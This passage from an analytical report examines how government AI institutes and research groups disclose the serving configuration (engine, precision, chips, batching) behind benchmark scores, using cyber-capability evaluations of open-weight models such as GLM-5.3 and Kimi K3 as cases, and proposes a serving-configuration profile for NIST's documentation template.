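Japan's AI Safety Institute found a fault of this kind in autumn 2026, according to a news report in 日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on ExploitBench. The benchmark's 41 tasks involve known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and are worth up to 16 points each.

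GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, far below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. According to the logs, it had never called the tool that scores an attack in 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute then changed three settings in its harness. It sent the model's earlier reasoning back with each new request, kept the reasoning it received in the context, and explicitly turned on reasoning mode. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34 points and GLM-5.2's to 3.37, putting GLM-5.3 ahead.

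These settings show how a model can do well on single questions and still fail as an agent, though they are not part of the serving configuration. A GPQA question has no earlier reasoning to send back, so a check on that benchmark would not have tested the first setting. Both of CAISI's reports list preserving internal reasoning among the settings CAISI took from the developer, so it was at least aware of this one.

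The institute changed all three settings at once, so it could not determine how much each contributed. It found the problem because the first result was absurd. If the fault had lowered GLM-5.3's score by only one or two points, the model would still have beaten its predecessor, and the institute might have had no reason to read the logs.

Z.ai's own score of about 8.70 supports the corrected result, so it serves as a reproduction check on an agent task. CAISI's score was higher, at about 9.8, but 日本時事新聞 notes that CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute made only one. CAISI published that assessment on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026). The assessment is the most recent model evaluation in NIST's list of CAISI publications.

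### British and joint reports

The UK AI Security Institute also tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in summer 2026. Its report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, estimates that the two models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. The report describes the tests themselves well. The models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They also had ten runs at a simulated attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

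The report does not name the inference engine, chips, precision or batch size, and it mentions no reproduction check. The only clue about how the institute served the models is a footnote on costs, which mentions that the institute did not use the developers' own services. It may have run the models itself or paid another company to do so. The difference matters because outside hosts can introduce faults of their own, as Epoch AI found.

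Serving faults in this kind of comparison tend to lower the open models' scores and make them look further behind. This is because developers run the closed models on servers they have tuned themselves, while testers or outside hosts run the open ones. UK AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare, so overestimating it would make defenders think they have more time than they do. The institute acknowledges that its set-up probably underestimates open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

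CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be similar to that of Opus 4.6, and the British institute reached the same conclusion from its short tasks. This agreement is reassuring. Readers can't tell whether the two agencies used different engines and chips, but if they did, each test checks the other's result under a different configuration.

A joint report by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) discloses even less. The July 2026 report covers a preliminary test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agencies say they ran only some of their tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they don't describe. The report appeared four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, so the agencies probably used a hosted service or an early copy of the weights.

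The hosting limited the evidence as well as the disclosure. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based only on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench, and the agencies warn that its confidence interval is wider than those for other models. Their main conclusion is still fairly safe, because numerical noise can't explain the size of the gap between Kimi K3 and the strongest models. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3 also doesn't seem to have had the tool problems that affected GLM-5.3 in Japan, since it completed the whole 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts.

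Smaller differences are harder to interpret. By late October, the agencies had published four ExploitBench results for GLM-5.2.

| Tester | GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench |
|---|---|
| CAISI | 21.4% |
| UK AISI / CAISI | 24% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, original settings | 17.5% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, changed settings | 21.0% |

NIST (2026) released CAISI's result on 17 July, and the joint result followed six days later without an explanation of the difference. The agencies may have used another server or harness, or combined the attempts differently. The difference doesn't affect the ranking, since Kimi K3 scored 32%, but readers would have to ask the agencies how much GLM-5.2's score varies with the set-up.

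### Has disclosure grown?

CAISI's published descriptions became more detailed between late 2025 and July 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reported results for three DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks but gave no serving details. Because it was a press release, the omission is weak evidence about CAISI's practice at the time.

In its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI gave scores on eight capability benchmarks and referred readers to its earlier DeepSeek report for the method. That report came out five weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, so it can't list the chips or precision used for the new model. Reports can share a general method, but each model needs its own record of how it was served.

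The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation in May 2026 had a short section on serving that listed the chips and described a reproduction check. The GLM-5.2 assessment two months later added the source of the weights, the precision, the reason for choosing that precision, and a second check. The joint report on Kimi K3 then gave less information than either, so the improvement had not become standard practice. The missing details would have taken only a line or two in any of these reports, and with an open-weight model the agency has no product of its own to protect.

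### Closed models and outside hosts

The agencies have much less to disclose about closed models. CAISI says it tested those from OpenAI and Anthropic through cloud-based API services. The developer or its cloud partner chooses the engine, chips, precision and batching, so CAISI can report only what they tell it.

CAISI could still report what any API customer knows. The GLM-5.2 assessment gives names such as "GPT-5.5" but no full model identifiers, test dates for each model or names of the API services. CAISI is much more careful about safeguards, explaining that it measured the closed models' abilities with system-level safeguards off and their security with the safeguards that ordinary customers get. Because developers agreed to provide special versions without safeguards, CAISI is better placed than most testers to ask whether those versions ran on the same engine and in the same number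 format as the public ones.

Open-weight tests may develop the same problem. NIST has asked companies whether they could host open-weight models for CAISI's evaluations, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*. If a contractor runs the servers, CAISI will know the engine version and chip type only if the contractor reports them. The simplest solution would be a contract that requires the start-up log and container digest for every test and allows CAISI to publish them.

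## Which checklist or official template to follow

Several governments and research groups have published checklists or templates for reporting AI evaluations. These commonly cover the model's version, the prompts and the sampling settings, but seldom directly cover the serving configuration. An evaluator can use one to structure a report but will usually have to add the engine, chips, precision and batching.

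### The international network's guide

The most relevant official text is *Best Practice*, a guide to automated tests of language models from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network consists of nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, plus the European Union. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its copy, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, on 24 July 2026. The guide is for third-party evaluators and has no scoring system.

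The network warns, under "Model provider and serving configuration", that providers may serve the same model with different context lengths or quantization. It asks evaluators to document "the provider used and any known serving details". Elsewhere it asks them to record the model version, the commit of their code, all relevant settings, and which settings they tried and discarded and why. If evaluators count the engine as a setting, readers can see whether they picked the one that gave the best score.

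The word "known" suits customers of a managed API, who can report very little. It is less helpful to evaluators who run the model themselves, because they know dozens of details and have to guess which ones readers need. They could follow the guide by writing "served with vLLM" or by attaching the full startup log.

Stanford HAI's *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024) objected to similar wording in an earlier American draft, which asked for a "methodological description". Developers could interpret the phrase differently and unintentionally leave out key details, so Stanford HAI wanted the guidance to list what they should report. Its own list included prompts and "inference parameters". That term is also ambiguous, since many people would take it to mean temperature and token limits but not the engine.

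The network warns that quantization choices, engine bugs, misconfigured chat templates and changes by the provider can all degrade a model. To catch such faults, it advises evaluators to compare their results with published scores and investigate any large discrepancy. However, it suggests doing this with the exploratory set used for early experiments, which it says typically has two to five questions.

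Five questions are far too few to detect a serving fault reliably. Suppose a fault lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 70%. The model would still get at least four of the five right 53% of the time. Evaluators could instead use the tuning set, which the network suggests should be 70% to 80% of the benchmark. On a tuning set of 150 questions, the same fault would cause about 30 extra wrong answers, far more than chance would explain.

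### Canada, the EU and NIST's benchmark draft

Canada belongs to the network and has published its own advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post from its department for innovation, science and economic development (ISED). The post asks for the model's version and any other settings that could affect the results, such as temperature and prompts. Read literally, this includes the engine, because changing the engine has moved a score by 17 points. But evaluators who don't know that will probably report only the version, temperature and prompts.

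ISED also wants almost every evaluation to include a confidence interval. In its example, a score of 83 correct answers out of 100 has an interval of 74% to 89%. This interval reflects only the uncertainty from which questions were chosen, and a report that copies the example should say so.

The American counterpart to the network's guide is NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations that CAISI released in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is for technical staff who evaluate language models and agents and covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and reporting the results. The public could comment until 31 March. In July, the network still referred evaluators to the January draft for details on inference settings.

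Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes several practices that would help disclose how a model was served. Evaluators should document the evaluation protocol's settings, consider publishing the result on each question and, as an emerging practice, release transcripts. The draft also warns that an error analysis may omit factors such as prompt format, and the same warning applies to the inference engine.

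Neither NIST's announcement nor the Princeton comment mentions engines, chips or number formats. The Princeton researchers mainly asked for more attention to reliability, including several runs of every task. They ran each task five times in their own study of 14 models, but repeated runs on one server don't reveal differences between servers. An evaluator who follows NIST AI 800-2 should therefore list the serving configuration among the protocol settings.

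The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI carries more weight, because companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The international network notes that an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, internal validity and external validity. This requirement affects record-keeping even if no outsider reruns the test, because a developer that updates its engine every week and saves no version number can't repeat its own evaluation a month later.

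### A model without its server

NIST is also preparing a standard for the documents that developers publish about their datasets and models. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is the first public draft, released in July as NIST AI 300-1. NIST plans to revise it and submit it to the American committee for AI standards, which can propose it to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The standard would be voluntary, but a developer could claim to conform only after meeting every requirement marked "shall".

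In the draft, an AI model consists only of its architecture and parameters, so the engine, chips and batching are not part of it. Precision is harder to classify. An FP8 copy has different parameters from the BF16 original, so it is arguably a different model. But storing only the key-value cache in FP8 changes how the model runs without changing its parameters.

This definition works well for properties such as a model's size but badly for test scores, because a developer could meet it and still report a GPQA score without saying what software and hardware ran the test.

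Amironesei and Dunietz explain that NIST drew the line there because it found no principled way to include only some of the components that developers usually serve with a model, such as filters that check its output. They add that NIST considers documentation of whole AI systems too immature to standardize. They asked reviewers how the scope could grow without covering entire systems.

### What researchers have proposed

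*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed standard for frontier developers' reports. Its eight authors came from organizations including METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford HAI, and they consulted 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities, though its authors expect it to extend easily to areas such as cybersecurity. It has 28 criteria, and a report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partially satisfies.

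None of the 28 criteria in the summary checklist mentions the engine, hardware, precision or batching. For full credit on the closest criterion, which concerns elicitation, a report must give the sampling parameters and the "resource ceilings", such as the maximum number of tokens or the maximum time per answer.

Readers need the serving configuration to interpret a time limit, because generation speed determines how many tokens the model can produce before time runs out. In STREAM's example answer, an invented developer allows 16,384 tokens and 120 seconds per response. A server would have to generate about 137 tokens per second to reach the token limit. At 60 tokens per second, it would run out of time after 7,200 tokens, less than half the limit. Two developers could therefore report the same limits even though one's model had far fewer tokens to reason with.

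Serving details would also fit under two other criteria. Under one, the developer states which version of the model it tested and whether that version was identical to the deployed one. That comparison could cover the number format and engine as well as the weights. Under the other, the developer reports results from alternative testing conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, or states that it tried none. Scores from a second serving configuration would fit there.

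Reed and colleagues, who all helped write STREAM, used it to compare three developers' reports. This shows that people who know the standard can apply it to real reports, but it isn't evidence that developers use it to write them.

The EvalEval Coalition, which maintains the Every Eval Ever format, has a website that builds a standard record of each result from existing data, without asking evaluators to fill in another form. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Evaluation Cards*. They reviewed 52 papers, extracted 730 separate recommendations from them, and interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff. By June 2026 the site covered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models.

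Evaluation Cards adopts Every Eval Ever's optional fields for the platform and engine, such as `inference_engine.version`, but they don't affect the site's reproducibility check. For an ordinary benchmark, the check looks only for the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out seeds, hardware and determinism. A result can therefore pass even if its record has no information about the server.

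Although this check is short, about 96.5% of the results lacked at least one required setting. The site shows readers what is missing and gives no grades or pass marks.

A second check flags results for the same model and benchmark that differ by more than five percentage points. Among 181 groups of scores from several organizations, 94 exceeded that limit. For example, QwQ-32B had an MMLU-Pro score of 76.4% from one source and 12.0% from another. That gap is several times larger than any engine effect in the experiments by Pape and colleagues, so a fault in the prompt or answer extraction is more likely. The site lists the recorded settings that differ between two sources, but it can show a difference in engine only if both sources recorded theirs. The five-point limit also ignores sampling variance, and on a 30-problem test such as AIME'24, a difference of two problems exceeds it.

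*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, proposes an "evaluation pipeline card" whose entry on inference covers decoding parameters, the token budget, stop sequences, the policy on seeds, "serving behavior" and "relevant backend constraints". A benchmark's developers would write one card for each scored task, since settings can differ between tasks. Evaluators would put details specific to the tested model in a separate record of the run. This division is sensible because the developers know, for example, that a task needs room for 32,000 tokens, but only the evaluator knows which engine ran the model.

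Two smaller proposals come from the audits of published papers. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's proposal covers the engine but not the chips, precision or batching. Pattnayak and Bhatia's ReproEvalCard is useful for agent tests because it includes controls on randomness and records of the intermediate steps.

### The texts compared

The table gives the entry in each text that comes closest to a request for the serving configuration.

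| Text | Closest entry | Scoring | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| International network's guide | "Model provider and serving configuration"; names quantization and context length | None | Official guidance since July 2026 |
| ISED's post | Any settings that could affect results; names temperature and prompts | None | Advice to evaluators |
| NIST AI 800-2, draft | Settings of the evaluation protocol, as described by Princeton University | Voluntary practices | Cited by the network and ISED |
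| NIST AI 300-1, draft | Defines a model as architecture and parameters; profiles can extend its templates | Conformity with the templates | Public comments closed in September 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Reproducibility of evaluations | Commitment by companies that sign | Part of the EU's system for general-purpose AI |
| STREAM | Model version, sampling parameters and resource ceilings | 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of 28 criteria | Its authors scored three developers' reports |
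| Evaluation Cards | Optional fields for platform, engine name and engine version | Flags for missing fields, no grades | About 102,000 results |
| Evaluation pipeline card | "Serving behavior" and "relevant backend constraints" | A recommendation to benchmark developers | Proposed in September 2026 |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi's five categories | Engine, under inference settings | 0, 0.5 or 1 in each category | Its authors scored 12 papers |
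| ReproEvalCard | Controls on randomness and records of intermediate steps | An audit of papers | Its authors audited 55 papers |

These texts cover hardware less than any other part of the serving configuration. The network's guide mentions batching, but only to explain why outputs can vary at temperature zero. It doesn't list batch size or the number of open requests as details evaluators should report.

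### A serving profile for NIST's template

The gap can be filled without changing the definition of a model in the draft NIST AI 300-1, because the draft allows its templates and their requirements to be extended through a "profile". A group of evaluators could write a serving profile that adds a "serving configuration" field to every reported test score.

This would also avoid NIST's problem of deciding where a system ends, because the new field would describe how a score was measured rather than what the product contains. A battery's data sheet can similarly give the temperature during a capacity test without treating the temperature as part of the battery.

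In the draft's vocabulary, a field can have subfields. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A short profile might look like this, with entries for the invented Example-32B test:

| Subfield | Status | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | Shall | vLLM 0.10.2, with changed defaults in `serve.sh` |
| Precision | Shall | Weights, activations and key-value cache in BF16 |
| Chips | Shall | Two NVIDIA H100 SXM GPUs, holding one copy of the model |
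| Batching | Shall | 1 to 32 requests per batch |
| Match with the released model | Shall | Same weights and number format |
| Sensitivity | Should | Not measured; no second configuration tried |
| Log | Should | `server.log`, with its SHA-256 hash |

The field has to accompany each score because a developer may run different benchmarks on different servers. If all the scores came from one configuration, the developer could fill in the profile once and refer to it from each score.

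The profile should accept "not disclosed by provider" as an entry so that evaluators who use a managed API can also conform. But developers could then write "not disclosed" in every row of their own model cards. To prevent this, the profile could require a developer that withholds the engine, precision, chips or batching to fill in the sensitivity row with the scores from two configurations and the number of questions whose results changed.

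Comments on the draft were due by 16 September 2026, but Amironesei and Dunietz write that NIST may still consider later input as the document moves through the standards process. Evaluators can already add these seven rows to any model card without waiting for an official profile.

### Do evaluators fill in long checklists?

The main objection to adding another set of fields is that people will ignore them or fill them in badly. Reuel and colleagues argue that checklists are tiring to complete, duplicate work across teams and leave the information in separate documents that are hard to compare. They add that developers have not widely adopted such documentation in the past.

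Reuel and colleagues' own data support the objection. Evaluation Cards has an optional field for developers to show whether they still maintain a model or benchmark. When the team analysed the site, the completion rate was 0.0% both for this field and for the one linking to a preregistered plan, while every result had a score. The site was new, so the rates may rise, but an optional field for chips could easily be left empty too.

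Effort doesn't explain every omission, however. Reuel and colleagues found 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outside tester. On average, the outside testers' records contained 16.6% of the basic reproducibility settings and the developers' contained none. A developer knows what temperature it used and can report it in a few words, though some may have done so in documents that the site didn't cover.

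There is also evidence that checklists can spread when an institution asks for them. McCaslin and colleagues describe the reproducibility checklist that the NeurIPS conference introduced in 2019 as perhaps the most successful in machine learning. But nearly a fifth of the papers in Pape and colleagues' survey of NeurIPS and similar conferences had neither usable code nor a named engine. Authors can carefully complete a general checklist and still omit the engine if no question covers it.

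Machine-readable logs remove most of the effort of disclosure, because a script can save the server's startup log automatically. This also avoids copying errors, and a program can compare hundreds of logs at once. Amironesei and Dunietz point out that thorough documentation takes time at first but can save an organization work later. Here, it saves work when a score looks wrong and someone has to find out why.

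A log alone is not enough. It records the number format used on the test server, but not why the evaluator chose that format or whether customers get the same one. Readers who don't know what to look for can also miss important facts in a long log. STREAM gives credit only for information in the report itself, so a developer that put every serving detail in a linked log would get no credit for those details. A few sentences in the report, backed by the log, serve both readers who need a summary and readers who want the full details.

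The amount of detail should also depend on what the result is for. ISED recommends disclosure in proportion to a system's potential impact and risk, and warns that rigid templates can encourage gaming. A quick comparison of two prompts on one server needs only the engine, its version and the precision. A published score needs the full log as well. If a score could trigger a safety measure or affect government policy, the evaluator should also test a second configuration.

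Scaling requirements in this way is risky because evaluators often don't know in advance which results will matter, and they can't recover an engine version that nobody saved. It is safer to scale only what people have to write and test, and to save the startup log every time. The international network acknowledges that it hasn't settled what evaluators with few resources should do first. Saving the log takes almost no effort, so it is a good place to begin.

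### A choice for each kind of report

For a research paper, the best choice is an Every Eval Ever record. Converters can fill in most of it, and it also supplies data for Evaluation Cards. The authors should add the precision, chips and batching under `additional_details` and state the main settings in one or two sentences of the paper. A paper on agents should also include the seed and the intermediate steps. The authors still have to answer the conference's own checklist, but it is unlikely to include a question about the serving configuration.

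A developer's model card or system card should follow STREAM for tests of dangerous capabilities, even outside chemistry and biology. Of the texts in the table, STREAM covers the most of what a reader needs to judge such a test, including the threat, the grading, the safeguards and the human comparison. The developer should add the seven rows of the serving profile, or the sensitivity statement if it wants to keep the hardware private. For other sensitive details, STREAM already accepts confirmation by an independent party. For the rest of the card, NIST AI 300-1 is a reasonable structure to try now, though its templates may change before it becomes a standard.

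Government institutes should start from the international network's guide, because their governments helped to write it and it is the only official text here with a heading for the serving configuration. They should interpret "any known serving details" to mean every row of the serving profile. An institute that runs an open-weight model itself knows all of these details. The guide largely leaves agent tests to other documents, including NIST AI 800-2, so reports on hacking or other long tasks should use both the guide and NIST AI 800-2.

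For each reproduction check, the institutes should also publish the developer's score, their own score, the number of questions and the largest difference they would accept. The British and American institutes' joint report on Kimi K3 came out one day before the Australian government published the guide, so their next joint report on an open-weight model will be a fairer test of whether the guide has changed what they disclose.
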